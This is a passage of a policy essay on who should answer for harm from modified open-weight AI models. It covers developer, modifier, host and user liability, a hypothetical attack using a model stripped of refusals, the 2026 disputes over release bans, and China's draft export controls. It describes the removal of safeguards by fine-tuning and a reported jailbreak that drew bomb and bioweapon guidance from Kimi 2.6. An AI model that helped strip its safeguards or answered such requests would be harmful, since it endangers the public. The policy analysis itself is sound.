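dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, by a supporter of open weights, states the underlying principle in its title. A base developer has no control over a downloaded copy, so by this principle the person running it should answer for it. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, similarly complains that policy keeps regulating the wrong thing. He sees the current fight as less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it.

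The principle that responsibility should follow control is attractive, but control changes over time. Before publication, the base developer has full control. A rule based only on who controlled the model on the day of the attack leaves out the decision to publish, which was the only decision that could have kept the model out of the attacker's hands.

#### Hosts, deployers and shared responsibility

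Companies that host or deploy derivatives are easier to find than pseudonymous modifiers, and they can act after release. According to Gomes, companies that deploy modified models can be liable for defects under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. He also proposes making platforms liable for hosting deployments on unverified hardware. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban on dangerous models could be enforced through the same companies, because most people need a hosting site to get the weights or a cloud provider to run them.

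That argument is convincing when applied to casual users and businesses, but weaker when applied to someone who has already downloaded a model that fits on a single machine. Gomes accepts that liability gives commercial companies an incentive but does little to curb non-commercial misuse, and concludes that no single kind of control is enough.

Sharing responsibility is a natural approach, but it can fail if the duties are so vague that each party blames the next. It would work better if each party's duty matched something it could do. The base developer would test a worst-case derivative before release. Anyone publishing a derivative would disclose what they had changed and keep safeguards against a few severe harms. Hosts would act on models they knew to be dangerous, and users would be responsible for how they used the models.

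### One attack under each rule

Suppose a company publishes the 400-billion-parameter model after spending $132 million to train it, enough that SB 1047 would have covered it. Ben, using a pseudonym, spends $200 removing the model's refusals and uploads the result to a hosting site. Dana downloads it, runs it on rented chips and has it turn recent security fixes into working attacks, as GLM-5.3 could for about $1,000 each. She uses them to disable an electricity company's systems, causing $600 million of damage, enough to count as a critical harm under the bill.

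| Rule | Duties before the attack | Who could answer for it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed | Base developer: test for later modifications, take reasonable care over safeguards, withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable. Ben: none | Base developer, if it broke a duty and its model materially enabled the harm | Proving both |
| SB 53 | Base developer: publish a report and, if large, a risk framework. Ben: none | Base developer, for breaking those duties but not for the damage | The developer largely sets its own standards |
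| EU AI Act | Base developer: evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks. Ben: none | Base developer, through a fine or a recall | A recall does not reach Dana's copy |
| Modifier and user responsible | Ben: not to publish a copy without safeguards. Dana: to obey criminal law | Ben and Dana | Finding them, and their inability to pay |
| Host responsible | Hosting site: remove the copy. Cloud provider: act on signs of misuse | Either company, if it ignored its duty | Dana could use another site or her own machine |

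Under SB 1047, whether the base developer was at fault would have depended on what it did before release. If it had fine-tuned a private copy for hacking, found little danger and kept good records, it could probably have shown reasonable care, and only Ben and Dana would have been at fault. If it had only counted how often the model refused requests, California's Attorney General would have had a strong argument that the developer ignored an obvious risk.

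The Attorney General would still have had to prove that the model did something Dana could not easily have done without it. The best evidence would have been Dana's own records, which investigators would have had only if they had caught her or the cloud provider had kept them. The exception for public information would probably not have helped the developer, because the security fixes were public but the working attacks were not.

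The maximum penalty for a first violation, 10% of the training cost, would have been $13.2 million, or about 2% of the damage, not counting any compensation a court ordered. That is a modest deterrent for a large company. The bill's main constraint was the duty to withhold a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Because of the drafting mistake in the final text, Ben's cheap copy also might not have counted as a derivative.

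A rule aimed at Ben would have been clear but almost useless in this case, because he might have been in another country and could never have paid $600 million. Such a rule could still discourage people who publish altered models under their own names, or companies that sell them. Dana was committing a crime whichever rule applied, so a new duty for users would have added little.

The hosting site was perhaps in the best practical position to intervene. Many uploaders advertise that they have removed a model's refusals, so a search easily finds those copies. If the site had deleted Ben's upload within a day, Dana might have had to look elsewhere or make her own version, which would have delayed an expert very little and an amateur somewhat more. The cloud provider had less information to act on. SB 1047's customer checks would not have covered Dana because she did not train a model.

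### The 2026 dispute over restricting releases

In 2026 debate shifted from who is responsible for a modified model to whether companies should publish the strongest models at all. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and reports soon followed that American officials might stop US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed it, according to dri.es.

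The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". It still opposes prohibition, arguing that closed models can also fail or suffer breaches and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It calls for protections tied to demonstrated harms and compares open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair.

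The comparison with software is only partly right. Outsiders can find faults in an open-weight model, as they can in software. But software patches work because users want them, and someone who prefers a model without refusals will not install a safer version. The letter also proposes no rule for who should be responsible when a modified copy does harm.

Amodei's statement came a few days later. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open weights, and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory tests of cyber, biological and alignment risks for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with less capable ones exempt. ("Alignment" here means whether a model behaves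 as its developers intend.)

Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly over its assumption that wide access helps defenders, because he expects biology to favour attackers. He argues that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, whereas producing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. This is a prediction, though a reasonable one. For open-weight models, his tests would be useful only if testers fine-tuned each model first.

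Commercial interests make the public positions hard to interpret. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models. It also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. A company can lobby for such restrictions and still oppose a ban on all open weights, but the lobbying makes Anthropic's denial narrower than it first sounds.

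According to the same New York Times report, the White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by 15 October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Washington was instead relying on procurement bans and support for American competitors, while companies built technical defences against distillation.

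#### China's October draft

In July, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cited a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that by August officials were moving towards a three-tier system. Under it, developers could release basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

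On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* lists several alternative triggers for advanced models, including 10²⁶ FLOP of training, 2 trillion parameters and a place in a global top ten. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule, in which the parameter and ranking tests apply only to models trained on "important data". A ministry spokesperson justified the plan by citing the risk that criminals or other groups might use the technology to attack critical infrastructure.

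The draft would still allow open releases. Open-source technologies would get streamlined procedures such as automatic licences, and API access would remain free of controls. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must already register covered transfers in advance, which it calls unprecedented for a draft. Consultation ran until 15 November (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026). The proposal had not stopped Moonshot from publishing the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro, well above the size limit, before that date.

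Critics doubt that safety is the draft's main purpose. The Indian Express argues that the triggers would cover almost any Chinese frontier model, whether or not it is risky, and that leaving APIs open keeps foreign users dependent on Chinese suppliers. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* describes a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a demonstration that Beijing could shut off the supply. These readings fit the text better than a pure safety motive does, because a model's usage ranking is a poor indicator of whether it can help with an attack.

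Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes letting leading laboratories cooperate on security without antitrust risk if they release capable open-weight models on a schedule, after those models pass independent risk evaluations. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* considers policies that obstruct American open-weight development the greatest threat to the country's lead. Such policies would also take something from users, since an AI can be its user's own property only if its weights are open, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* observes. The same piece notes that open weights also make gatekeeping impossible.

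### Other triggers

#### Measured capability

A law could make someone responsible when a derivative becomes more dangerous than its base model, however little compute that took. In symbols, the duty would begin when

C(derivative) − C(base) > m

where C is the score on a test of dangerous ability and m is a permitted margin. This would catch effective narrow training and distillation, which compute thresholds miss.

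If regulators compared a derivative with the base model as released, removing refusals would look like a large gain in ability. A model scores zero on questions it refuses, so anyone who removed gpt-oss's refusals would seem to have created abilities that OpenAI built. A fair comparison would use a version of the base model with its refusals already removed. Only the base developer is likely to have that version's score before release, so it would need to publish the score, much as a relative compute threshold requires it to publish training compute. Small derivative developers would also need a cheap test, since few could measure dangerous ability on their own.

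Toh and Jain propose three tiers that determine who may obtain a model. An independent body would assign each model a tier according to its ability, autonomy, field of use and demonstrated safety. Training compute could set only a minimum tier. If testers showed that a model's safeguards could be removed, it would get the narrowest access its tier allowed, or move up a tier until its developer supplied better evidence. Every model that Hossain and colleagues attacked would probably fail that test, so the rule would burden open-weight models of moderate ability most. Toh and Jain want the weakest models to stay open.

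#### Deliberate removal of safeguards

This trigger directly targets people like Ben. It needs no compute figure, and a regulator could find many breaches by searching a public site. But fine-tuning can remove refusals by accident, so the law would have to require proof of intent or use an objective measure, such as a large fall in the refusal rate. It would also need exceptions for security research.

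Users can also defeat safeguards without making a derivative. According to CBS News, the security company Mindgard spent a week manipulating the instructions given to Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 until the model explained how to make bombs and offered plans for a bioweapon attack. A rule against altered weights would not cover this. Such a rule would be most defensible if it applied only to people who publish models that have been stripped of refusals and are dangerous without them. That would exempt the many harmless stripped models on Hugging Face.

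#### Number of users

China's draft is the nearest existing example, because one of its rankings measures usage. A user count suits harms that grow with scale, such as fraud or intimate images made without consent. That count would have missed Dana, who needed only one copy. The 3,500 altered models made with one editing tool had 13 million downloads together, an average of about 3,700 each, so a threshold in the millions would exempt nearly all of them. Downloads are also an unreliable count of users.

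#### Controls on chips

Gomes would use hardware to trigger the obligations. Chips would record training runs in a form that others could verify, and would limit how much computing an unverified job could use. This could expose a large hidden training run. But removing a model's refusals takes minutes on one chip, so a limit low enough to prevent it would also stop most hobbyists from fine-tuning anything. Older chips without the feature would also remain in use for years.

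#### Licensing of weights

A government could require a license before anyone published the weights of a capable model. The advantage is that the government can act while the developer still controls every copy. The United States has been reluctant to do this. A Commerce Department export rule, since rescinded, covered the weights of some advanced models but exempted published weights, because the department judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time.

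American licensing would also face a constitutional challenge. An article in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech, which would subject restrictions to strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models at all.

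Regulators could not fully enforce a licensing requirement on models already in circulation. Hosts and cloud providers would comply, but private copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would keep working. For future models, lawmakers would have to decide whether a base model's licence also covered its derivatives. If every derivative needed its own licence, the licensing office would have to examine thousands of fine-tuned copies, most of them harmless. If the base model's licence covered them all, the office would have to assess the base model as though someone had already removed its refusals.
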